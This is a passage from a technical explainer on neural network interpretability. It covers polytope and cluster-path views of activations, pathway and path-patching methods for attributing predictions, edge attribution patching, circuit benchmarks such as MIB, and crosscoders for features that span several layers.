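The researchers also moved step by step from one image's activation vector to another's and estimated the density of boundaries around each point. In an early layer, the density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, though they call the trend relatively weak. Averaged over 200 such sequences, the density again rose near the midpoint in early layers but was flatter in later ones. The researchers attribute the rise to the blended vectors being unlike anything the network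 normally produces. If that is correct, a high density of boundaries can indicate an unusual input as well as a change of meaning.

### Where a direction stops keeping its meaning

The third prediction was that dense boundaries would mark the points where scaling a vector changes its meaning. Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors in InceptionV1 up and down and recorded boundary density and each class's score.

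The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. This "shell" of boundaries appeared in every direction tested, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. A vector crossed fewer and fewer boundaries as it was scaled up, but the predicted class still changed many times. So at best, the boundaries mark the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

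The predicted class can change inside a single polytope, and the polytope's affine map is enough to explain why. If the activation vector is v and the scaling factor is s, the class scores inside the polytope are sAv + t, where t does not depend on s. Suppose one class scores 2s + 3 and another 3s + 1. The first leads 5 to 4 at s = 1, and the second leads 10 to 9 at s = 3, although no gate has flipped. A researcher who knew every boundary therefore still could not tell where the predicted class changes.

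### Objections to the polytope view

Some of the most useful criticism of Black and colleagues' work is in the comments on their September 2022 discussion forum post. One reader pointed out that a transformer's normalization steps preserve a vector's direction but may move it into another polytope, and that the scaling factor depends on every feature present. This should push a transformer towards using meaningful directions.

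Sharkey found this reasonable but replied that a network can have both. In the small network without biases, for example, every boundary passes through the origin, so each polytope is a wedge that extends to infinity and can be described as a set of directions. Sharkey added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation probably has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere.

A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, develops the objection. LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization step, makes an MLP layer apply the same affine map to a vector and to any positive multiple of it. But a commenter noted that this holds only when the whole residual stream points in the vector's direction, with no other features present.

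The argument also covers only one MLP layer at a time. Ignoring attention, doubling the stream x gives 2x + MLP(x) after the layer, because normalization keeps the MLP's input the same. The MLP's output is now a smaller share of the sum, so the stream enters the next layer pointing in a different direction and may turn on different neurons there. Length can therefore still affect a code that spans several layers. Transformers can also work without normalization. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with only a small increase in loss (0.03 for the largest).

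Another objection was that the clustering results are unsurprising. Any network that handles similar inputs similarly will give them similar activation vectors, so clusters of whole vectors should have clear meanings whether or not polytopes matter. A much more striking result would be that, along a single direction with several meanings, each meaning occupies a separate range of values. Sharkey's description of the clustering experiments confirms that they did not test this. The NMF experiment came closer, but most of its directions had only one meaning to begin with, so the prediction about directions with several meanings is still largely untested.

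The hardest objection is about combining features. A reader asked how polytopes would help to combine a photograph of a duck with a feature for "taken on a sunny day" to get a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, one adds the sunny direction to the duck's activation vector. The reader suggested that one might do the same with codes by finding the gates that sunny pictures have in common and flipping those gates for the duck. But gates depend on one another, so flipping some of them may give a code that no input can produce.

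Clustering puts each input in exactly one group, so a group may stand for a whole combination of features. Ten independent yes-or-no properties would need up to 1,024 clusters, whereas a dictionary could describe them with ten entries. Sharkey called this one of the major problems to solve before polytopes can be really useful, and suggested looking for directions in the space of codes instead, but expected those directions to interact. Black and colleagues leave open whether the polytope view is worth its added complexity.

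### One label per layer

A code with a digit for every neuron is also far too long to read. A shorter code describes an input by a sequence of labels, one per layer. *YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) does this with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves by applying a series of threshold tests. The first tree is trained to predict the network's output scores from the raw input. The next uses the first layer's activations to predict the remaining error, and so on up to the second-to-last layer. An input's code is the list of leaves it reaches.

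Zharov and colleagues use a separate tree for each layer because a single tree using all layers might rely only on the last few, which are closest to the answer. They then train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to describe how inputs with one code differ from the rest. Because the trees only imitate the network, the researchers advise against explaining inputs where the imitation is poor or the code is rare.

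In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) get their labels from the activations alone. They run the training data through the network and sort each chosen layer's activation vectors into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that places K centers so that each vector lies close to one of them. A new input gets the label of the nearest center at each layer, and these labels form a path. For example, 2→5→1 means that the input fell into group 2 at the first chosen layer, group 5 at the next and group 1 at the last. An earlier method, PathFinder, introduced the general idea, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler add ways to measure how well it works.

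A cluster path is shorter than a full on-off code but lacks that code's main advantage, because inputs with the same path can have different gates and therefore different affine maps.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested whether the paths would reveal a shortcut they had planted. They trained a small network on photographs of cats and dogs, with a red patch on about 90% of the cats and a blue patch on 90% of the dogs. The network learned to rely on the patches. Its accuracy was 96.5% on similar images but 54% when the patch colors were random.

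Nearly all of 10,000 images followed one of three paths through four layers. One path had 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. These images included 52 cats, so at least 50 cats with blue patches shared a path with the dogs. This is good evidence that an image's path depends on its patch rather than the animal. A second path similarly contained the images with red patches, and the third had 847 images with patches of assorted colors. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report "purity", the share of images on a path that belong to its most common class. It was 0.96 with the original patches and 0.54 with random ones. These figures almost equal the network's accuracy, as expected if the paths mostly repeat its predictions.

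A second network classified the hair color of celebrities. To test what its earlier layers contribute, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) was trained to predict the network's answer from either the final layer's group label or the whole path. With five groups in the final layer, the forest matched the network on 71% of images using the label alone and on 81% using the whole path. With fifteen groups, it matched on about 90% using the whole path. The earlier layers helped more when the final layer had fewer groups, so some of what they add may be detail that a finer division of the final layer would also supply.

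The paths were less stable than the predictions. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler slightly rotated, shifted and resized the face images, about 90% of the predictions stayed the same, but only about 77% of the layer labels did. They consider this an early warning that the network's internal processing is drifting. Some of the difference may also come from the method, because an activation vector near the border between two groups can change label when it moves only slightly.

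They also applied the method to a vision transformer, with 20 groups in each of three blocks and 100 in the output layer. Only 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths occurred, but that was still far too many to examine one by one, and the thousand most common paths covered less than half of the images. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to name the groups by comparing images whose paths differed at a single layer. Its labels for the first block included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones".

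Rare paths can also expose unusual inputs. Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped six summary statistics of each layer, such as its mean and maximum, and flagged any image whose path was rare in the training data. They tested this method on seven kinds of outliers. Averaged over the seven, it ranked an ordinary image as more typical than an outlier about 97% of the time on each of three datasets. The best competing method reached 79% on CIFAR-10. One of the seven outlier sets came from the same collection of random images that they had used to choose the number of groups, which may have raised the scores slightly.

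Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that cluster paths show statistical correlation but don't guarantee causation. One path for gray hair contained mostly men in formal suits, and they infer that clothing very likely influenced the network. But suits may simply be common among the gray-haired men in the photographs. Testing whether the network uses them would require changing the clothing, or the activations that represent it, and seeing whether the prediction changes. A cluster path also cannot show how much any layer or neuron contributed to a particular prediction.

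## Scoring the paths behind a prediction

Unlike a cluster path, the sum over paths gives exact contributions to the answer, but it spreads them over too many paths to list. A practical method has to find the few that matter without going through the rest, which requires a definition of "matter". If the definition is the smallest set of units that still produces the same output, the method can pick units that the network never used.

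### Choosing neurons layer by layer

Lim and colleagues select neurons and then take all the paths that run through them. Their pathway is a connected set of neurons that covers a chosen number of layers (its depth), with up to a chosen number of neurons in each (its width). To explain why an image classifier favors a class, the algorithm works backward from the class scores:

1. In the last hidden layer, multiply each neuron's activation by its weight on every class score. This gives the neuron's contribution to each class.
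2. Put each neuron's contributions through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and note the share of the class in question.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest shares, up to the width, as long as the share is above 1 divided by the number of classes.
4. Move down a layer and calculate contributions again, counting only routes through neurons already kept. Repeat until the pathway has the chosen depth.

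In this example, the four-neuron network from earlier receives the input (2, 1), y is the score of one class, and a rival class always scores zero. Neuron c contributes 1 to y and d contributes 4, so their shares are 0.73 and 0.98. Both shares are above ½ and the width is 2, so the method keeps both neurons. Through c and d, b contributes 6 and a contributes −1 (−2 through c and 1 through d). The share of a is only 0.27, so the method drops a. The pathway is b, c and d, and its linear map is 2x₁ + 2x₂.

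That map gives 6, although the network's output is 5. It also changes which input looks more important. The network's exact map is x₁ + 3x₂, in which x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 3. In the pathway's map, they contribute 4 and 2. Lim and colleagues deliberately leave out neurons like a because the full on-off pattern adds up paths that favor a class and paths that oppose it, which "conveys mixed messages". This is a fair objection if the goal is to see what counted in the class's favor, but neuron a lowered the score, so an explanation without it omits part of the computation.

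A pathway is complete if it has at least one neuron in every hidden layer, and incomplete if it stops partway down. Below an incomplete pathway, the method uses every active neuron, computes the exact linear map of those lower layers, and feeds the result into the pathway's own map. In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, a complete pathway has a depth of 15. Deep pathways benefit from more width, but shallow ones do better when they are narrow, because a neuron near the output responds to a large part of the image and extra neurons tend to be less relevant.

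Multiplying each pixel's value by its weight in the pathway's map gives a heatmap of the image. Lim and colleagues graded these heatmaps with two standard tests. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, highest-scoring first, and the deletion test removes them from the original in the same order. The score for each test is the area under a curve showing how well the network recognizes the class as the pixels change, so a good heatmap scores high on insertion and low on deletion. In this table, "all active neurons" means the exact map for the full on-off pattern. Integrated gradients is a standard method that averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline, such as a blank image, and the real one.

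| Network and test | Pathway | All active neurons | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.936 | 0.883 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.176 |
| ResNet-18, insertion | 0.805 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| ResNet-18, deletion | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, insertion | 0.833 | 0.742 | 0.790 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, deletion | 0.239 | 0.142 | 0.148 |

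Pathways had the best insertion score every time but never the best deletion score. This might be because they keep only what supports the class, so the heatmap highlights enough pixels for recognition but not necessarily all the pixels the network could use if those were removed. Both tests also score pixels rather than neurons, so they are only indirect evidence that the pathway contains the right neurons.

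Pathways can also break an explanation into parts. Lim and colleagues started separate pathways from single neurons in the last hidden layer, and one highlighted a fox's eyes while another highlighted its ear. When the network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the "prison" pathway highlighted a background that resembles prison bars.

### Why preserving the output is not enough

An earlier method, critical data routing paths, instead uses adjustable gates to look for the essential part of a network. It attaches a gate to each output channel of each layer, then trains the gates separately for every image so that as few as possible stay open while the prediction stays the same. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, point out that this takes a long time for a single image and produces a description of 15,104 numbers for the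 classifier ResNet-50.

Their own "effective path" method needs no training. It starts at the predicted class's neuron, ranks that neuron's inputs by weight times activation, and keeps the fewest that together supply at least half of the neuron's value. It repeats this for each neuron kept, down to the pixels. In the small network at (2, 1), d supplies 4 of y's 5, b supplies 3 of d's 4, and x₁ supplies 2 of b's 3, so the effective path is x₁ → b → d → y. Each step keeps more than half of a neuron's value, but the whole path contributes only 2 of y's 5.

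An effective path is a list of neurons and connections, so Qiu and colleagues could merge the paths of all images in a class. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the overlap between two digits' merged paths (shared connections as a fraction of all connections in either path) averaged about 0.5. It was 0.60 for 5 and 8, while the digit 1 overlapped least with the others. Qiu and colleagues also used overlap to detect adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The path of such an image usually overlaps less with the path of its predicted class than a normal image's path does.

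Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a basic problem with searching for the fewest neurons that preserve the output. Removing a neuron changes the input to later neurons and can switch on one that was off. The reduced network may then depend on neurons that were inactive in the original.

This happens in the small network at the input (4, 0). Neurons a and b are both 4, the total for c is 4 − 8 = −4, so c is off, and d and y are both 8. Without a, c and d each receive 4 from b, and y is still 8. So b, c and d reproduce the output exactly, as do a, b and d, the three neurons that were actually on. Because the two sets are the same size, searching for the smallest sufficient set does not favor the correct one.

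Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show how many originally inactive neurons a pruned pathway can contain. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the least effect on the output and never removes one that is off. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the neurons were left, and about 69% of those had been off originally. For the trained gates behind critical data routing paths, the figure was about 8%, but only if all the gates started at 1. With random starting values, the pathways matched the originally active neurons much less closely. The original work on these paths started the gates at 1 without discussing the choice, and that starting value may be why its pathways looked meaningful.

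Khakzar and colleagues' remedy is to rank neurons by contribution, which they estimate from each neuron's activation and the gradient of the output, so a neuron that is off scores zero. The selection rules of Lim and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues exclude such neurons for the same reason. When Khakzar and colleagues build a simplified network from the pathway, they also hold the remaining neurons at their original values instead of setting them to zero, so that no gate flips.

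The pathways were tested by generating images that maximized the reduced network's response. With 98% of the neurons removed, the contribution-based pathways for a photograph of figs still produced recognizable figs, while most of the pruning-based pathways produced something like noise.

### Expanding a transformer into paths

The residual stream lets paths skip layers, and Elhage and colleagues worked out the consequences for transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. With one attention layer, and ignoring normalization, the scores for the token that follows position i are

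scores = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · U OVʰ E tⱼ

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, E is the embedding matrix, and U is the final map from the stream to the scores. Aʰᵢⱼ is the fraction of head h's attention at position i that goes to position j. The term U E tᵢ is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each other term is a path through one head.

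The formula separates a head's OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head writes to the stream if it attends to a given token, from its QK (query-key) circuit, which determines where it attends. The head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and a softmax turns the match scores into the fractions Aʰᵢⱼ. With these fractions held fixed, the output is a linear function of the tokens.

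Treating the circuits separately also explains some odd errors. If a single head raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit determines how much "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the head copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

With two attention layers, the expansion contains the direct path, a path through each single head, and a path through each pair of one first-layer head and one second-layer head. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths even without the MLPs.

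Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads a virtual attention head because the pair behaves like a single head. The pair's attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair moves information by two tokens. This way of combining heads is called V-composition, and in it the second head passes on what the first one wrote.

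The first head can also change where the second one attends, by altering its queries (Q-composition) or its keys (K-composition). Neither effect appears in the sum for the output, because the attention fractions are already fixed there. Finding them requires expanding the attention scores as well.

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, depend on K-composition. An example in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) is "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which GPT-2 continues with "athan". At the position of "athan", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes to the residual stream that it was "N". At the final "N", the query of a second-layer induction head matches positions preceded by "N". The head therefore attends to "athan", and its OV circuit raises the score of that token.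 The expansion of the output attributes this increase to the induction head alone, even though that head needs the first-layer head to find the right position.

Elhage and colleagues also checked whether virtual attention heads matter. They fixed the attention patterns and compared the model's loss when signals could pass through no heads, one head or two heads in a row. In their two-layer model, the paths through two heads made little difference to the loss. Their corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads read from more than one first-layer head, including one that attends to the last several tokens. The original diagram suggested that the induction heads read from just one, partly because of a software bug.

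MLPs fit less neatly into this expansion because their activation function is nonlinear and doesn't distribute over a sum of paths. A neuron's input can still be expanded into paths, and the neurons in the last MLP affect the scores linearly. For earlier MLPs, researchers can either fix the gates or treat the MLP as a black box and test what passes through it.

### Testing a path by experiment

Path patching takes the experimental route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To measure the direct effect of an earlier head on a later one, they proceed as follows:

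1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a comparison sentence in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, and save the earlier head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again with the earlier head's output taken from the comparison run and every other head held at its original output. The MLPs recompute. Save the input that the later head would now receive.
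4. Run the original sentence one last time, give the later head the saved input, and let everything after it recompute.

The path's effect is the resulting change in the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route that passes through another head. Researchers can alter only the later head's query, key or value input, which lets them distinguish the three kinds of composition.

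Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They found three heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, then four earlier heads that keep those three from attending to "John", and so on until they had a circuit of 26 heads. Two of these heads make the correct answer less likely.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. A network with two layers and a residual stream computes

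y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and the four x's on the right correspond to its four paths. Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = ReLU(z − 4). If x is 1, then f₁ receives 3 and outputs 0, and y is 3. Now change only the first x, the one that goes through both layers, to 3. Then f₁ receives 6 + 1 = 7 and outputs 3, while the other two terms stay at 2 and 1. The output rises to 6, so this path has an effect of 3.

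To test an explanation, a researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter and feeds an unrelated input through all the others. If the explanation is right, the output shouldn't change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for the induction heads of a small two-layer model. On their scale, an explanation scores 100% if the model's loss stays the same on every token, and 0% if the explanation does no better than treating all paths through the induction heads as irrelevant.

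| Paths that count as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account of induction | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, carried by any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also the last few tokens before each match | 55.2% |
| Also the token to be copied, as a cue for one head | 73.5% |

The standard account correctly described part of what these heads do, but left out most of it. The gain from including several recent tokens fits Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram. The last row reflects what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting, in which one of the heads tends to repeat certain earlier words, such as names, regardless of what came before them.

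The result of a path-patching experiment depends heavily on the comparison input. For prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input for one head lowered this to 82.5%, but using a prompt with a different number instead left it almost unchanged at 88.0%. The head seems to help recognize that the prompt contains a number, without affecting which number comes next. Only the second comparison shows that a study of how the model picks the number should exclude this head.

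Path patching also tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If the answer depends on a majority of several identical heads, any majority of them will pass the test, even though the others took part too. Paths that cancel each other out on the test data look unimportant. Disabling a head can also understate what it did, because other heads may compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that don't normally copy it started to do so.

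Scoring a single path takes only a few runs of the model, but scoring every path takes a lot of compute because there are so many. An algorithm called ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) instead searches over edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. It works backward from the model's output and removes each edge that barely affects the result. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that ACDC needs a separate run for every edge.

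### Estimating every edge at once

Gradients make it possible to score all edges together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge as

(value in the comparison run − value in the original run) × gradient of the result with respect to that value

This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward runs and one backward run, however many edges there are. It assumes that the result keeps changing at its initial rate as an edge goes from one value to the other, so it fails where the rate changes. In the example above, patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ changes its value from 2 to 6 and raises the output by 3. But f₁ is off at the original input, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

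Attention can cause the same error. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts almost all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so small changes to the key have almost no effect. A gradient method may then miss the token before the attended one, even though that earlier token is the reason the head attends there.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates agreed poorly with the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. On two of three tasks, though, EAP's ranking of edges recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did. A ranking can be accurate even when the individual scores have large errors, and the manually identified circuits were themselves imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest,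 which worked better than EAP alone on the task where they tried it.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how Hanna and colleagues improved EAP in 2024. Their version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the original and comparison inputs. In the example, f₁ is on for five sixths of the way from x = 1 to x = 3, so the estimate becomes 5/6 × 4, or about 3.3, which is much closer to the true effect of 3. It isn't exact because blending the inputs also changes what arrives along the other paths.

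More recent variants obtain their gradients differently. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding circuits, EAP-GP takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG and can help where the gradient nearly vanishes along parts of the straight line between the two inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues replace the ordinary gradient with RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass. They report that it works well for edges between whole heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1.

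The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still describes gradient scores as a local proxy that may fail basic checks. It rates the evidence from circuit discovery as stronger, but notes that the method takes more computation and is sensitive to the choice of comparison inputs. The two approaches work best together, with gradients narrowing the search and patching confirming the remaining candidates.

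### How to tell whether a circuit is good

Since 2025, researchers have compared these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers 12 combinations of a model and a task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include completing sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a comparison prompt and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The main score, CPR, averages this value over circuits of different sizes.

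The method at the top of the leaderboard, from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns a score for each component that determines which ones to keep. Each training step draws a random circuit size, leaves that number of top-scoring components mostly intact, and blends the rest toward their values from the comparison prompt. Training then raises the scores of components that help preserve the original answer. Because the size keeps changing, one training run produces a ranking that works for circuits of any size. Older methods of this kind need a new run for each size, so a full comparison takes about 50 times as much compute.

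This approach is closely related to gradient scores because, after a single ordinary training step, its component scores are on average equivalent to integrated gradients. Further training corrects the component scores by testing actual combinations of components.

A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score about 1 on the benchmark. The method scores 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, so the method's circuits favor the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that oppose the answer, such as the two heads that Wang and colleagues found.

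*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) confirms that this overshoot accounts for most of the leading method's advantage on CPR. The paper also proposes a method that takes interactions between components into account. It compares the two methods on CMD, another of the benchmark's measures, which penalizes a circuit for doing either worse or better than the full model. When the scores were added up over the 12 combinations and converted so that higher is better, the new method scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and the leading method scored 1.0. The leading method's one real advantage was that its circuits began to reproduce the model's behavior at smaller sizes.

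Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticize CPR for having no upper limit. It also depends mostly on large circuits, so even a random ranking of components scores about 0.25. They add a measure of how often a circuit favors the correct answer, with more weight on small circuits.

Learned circuits may also have the problem that Khakzar and colleagues found in image classifiers. Training favors components that give the right answer after the rest of the model has changed, whether or not they played the same role in the original run. None of these scores would reveal the difference, because they measure only the output. Researchers can check for it by comparing each component's activations in the circuit with its activations in the full model.

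Even a good circuit of heads and MLPs doesn't show what each part does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* calls this the major downside of automated methods. One response is to run the same kind of search on learned features, which people can often interpret from the text that activates them.

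## Crosscoders, which learn one feature for several layers

People can often interpret dictionary features, but when each layer has its own dictionary, a concept that persists across layers appears again in each one. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for a set of layers. Each feature has one strength per token, which helps rebuild the activation vectors of every layer in the set. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024 in a research note they described as preliminary.

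### The architecture and the loss

Let aˡ be the activation vector of layer l. The crosscoder multiplies each layer's vector by that layer's own encoder matrix Eˡ, adds up the results and applies a ReLU:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡaˡ + b)

The list f holds the strengths of all the features. Each layer also has its own decoder matrix Dˡ, which turns this same list into an estimate of the layer's vector:

âˡ = Dˡf + cˡ

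A crosscoder with only one layer is an ordinary SAE. With several layers, feature i has a reading vector and a writing vector dᵢˡ for each layer l, but only one activation strength. The length of dᵢˡ is the feature's decoder norm at layer l, which measures how strongly the feature appears there when active.

Suppose a concept of strength 3 appears as (3, 0) at layer 1 and as (0, 3) at layer 2. A single crosscoder feature with writing vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild both. Its reading vectors could be (½, 0) and (0, ½), so that each layer supplies 1.5 of the feature's strength. They could also be (1, 0) and (0, 0), so that all 3 comes from layer 1. The reconstruction is perfect and the decoder norms are the same in both cases, so the norms show which layers a feature writes to but can't show which layers it reads from.

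Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty, whose weight is λ:

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖)

The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the norms of its decoder vectors. Without the norms, the crosscoder could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Another option is to join a feature's writing vectors end to end and use the length of the resulting long vector:

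√(Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖²)

The two versions penalize features shared across layers differently. Suppose a feature has a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers. Per unit of strength, its penalty is 4 under the sum and 2 under the joint length. Four separate SAE features that always fire together would have a total penalty of 4. The sum therefore gives no advantage to merging features across layers, which makes a crosscoder's loss comparable to the total loss of a set of SAEs and allows layer-specific features to survive. The joint length lowers the penalty for merged features, so it favors features that spread over many layers, and these may hide steps that the model takes. However, it achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

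Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. Even without a lower penalty for merged features, merging helps a crosscoder because using one shared entry instead of four leaves three free for other concepts.

### Which layers a feature may read from

The crosscoder above is acausal, meaning its features read from all the layers they help to rebuild. A feature's contribution to rebuilding layer 3 can therefore depend on activations at layer 15. This is acceptable for cataloguing a model's concepts, but not for tracing how the model computes them, because layer 3 runs before layer 15.

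In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. In a strictly causal crosscoder, each feature predicts only what the model computes after the point it reads from. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs, are strictly causal.

In experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, weakly causal crosscoders needed roughly three to four times as many features as acausal ones to perform equally well. One likely reason is that a concept the model develops gradually may be hard to recognize from any single early layer. The researchers still considered the weakly causal design promising for studying circuits, because it lets them trace an effect at layer 10 directly back to a feature that reads at layer 1.

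### What counts as the same feature

A crosscoder treats patterns at different layers as one feature if they occur on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. An earlier paper, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), matched patterns by direction instead. It fitted one dictionary to the activation vectors of all 12 layers of the language model BERT, so a feature had the same direction at every layer but could have a different strength at each.

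This made it possible to see a feature become more specific from layer to layer. At the bottom of BERT, one feature responded to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 2 it responded mostly to "left" as a form of "leave", and by layer 4 the separation was almost complete. A simple classifier that used only the feature's strength at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

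A crosscoder couldn't describe this development with one feature, because a feature has only one strength per token. It would need one feature for the word "left" in early layers and another for the verb in later ones. But if a concept stays active on the same words while its direction changes across layers, a crosscoder represents it with one feature, while the dictionary of Yun and colleagues needs several.

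In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) returned to the same-direction rule. They trained a single modern SAE on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Since the stream carries information forward, they expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many tokens, features were active at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

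A natural explanation is that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, so a different dictionary entry fits it best at each one. Lawson and colleagues partly tested this by first applying a linear map to each layer's vectors to make them more like the final layer's. The results were much the same. However, the maps were trained to predict the model's output, not to line up individual features, so changes of direction may still be part of the explanation.

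Crosscoders don't require matching directions, so researchers also use them to compare two models. However, *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) found that many features that a standard crosscoder classed as shared had almost unrelated directions in the two models.

### How features change over 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer language model. They normalized the activations of each layer so that all layers would count about equally in the loss. Then they plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features across the layers. Most features had their largest norm at one layer and smaller norms at the layers before and after it. For a few features the norm dropped suddenly, but for many it declined gradually, and some had a substantial norm at most or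 all layers.

Features' directions drifted even across layers where the features remained strong, although most writing vectors stayed much more similar than expected by chance. The drift varied a lot between features. One feature's direction changed about as fast as its norm faded, while another's was fairly stable wherever the feature was strong. A third feature persisted through the whole model, but its direction changed rapidly.

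A smaller experiment suggests where the drift comes from. The researchers trained a crosscoder whose features read the residual stream just before an MLP and help reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The decoder norms separated the features into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the MLP's output, and those in both. Features found only in the output often represented more general concepts. One responded to words such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind.

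Features present both before and after the MLP had only weakly similar directions in the two places, on average. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs pass on many existing features along a new direction without changing them nonlinearly, which would rotate those features in the residual stream. For example, if the stream contains (2, 0) for a concept and the MLP adds (0, 2) whenever that concept is present, the sum is (2, 2), which points 45 degrees away from the original direction.

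*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, says crosscoders can distinguish features that persist unchanged from features that later layers modify. Decoder vectors show whether a feature's direction has changed, but it would take an intervention to find out whether the change affects the layers that read that direction.

### Narrower windows and gradual fading

If most features belonged to a few neighboring layers, a crosscoder wouldn't need to cover the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by letting each feature read from and write to only a window of K consecutive layers. K = 1 gives a separate SAE for each layer, and K = 18 gives the full crosscoder. They hoped to find a width that kept most of the benefit with much less training computation, but performance got worse roughly in proportion as the window narrowed, and no width offered a clearly best trade-off. A windowed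 crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same amount of computation. This fits the decoder norms, which also show no typical span.

Wide, gradual profiles aren't clear evidence of cross-layer superposition, because a feature that comes from a single layer can produce them too. What that layer writes stays in the residual stream, and normalization can make it appear to fade. Lawson and colleagues found that the stream's vectors grow longer in later layers of the models they studied. If layer 5 writes a vector of length 2 into a stream of length 10, and the stream grows to length 20 by layer 12, the vector's share of the normalized stream falls from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the vector hasn't changed.

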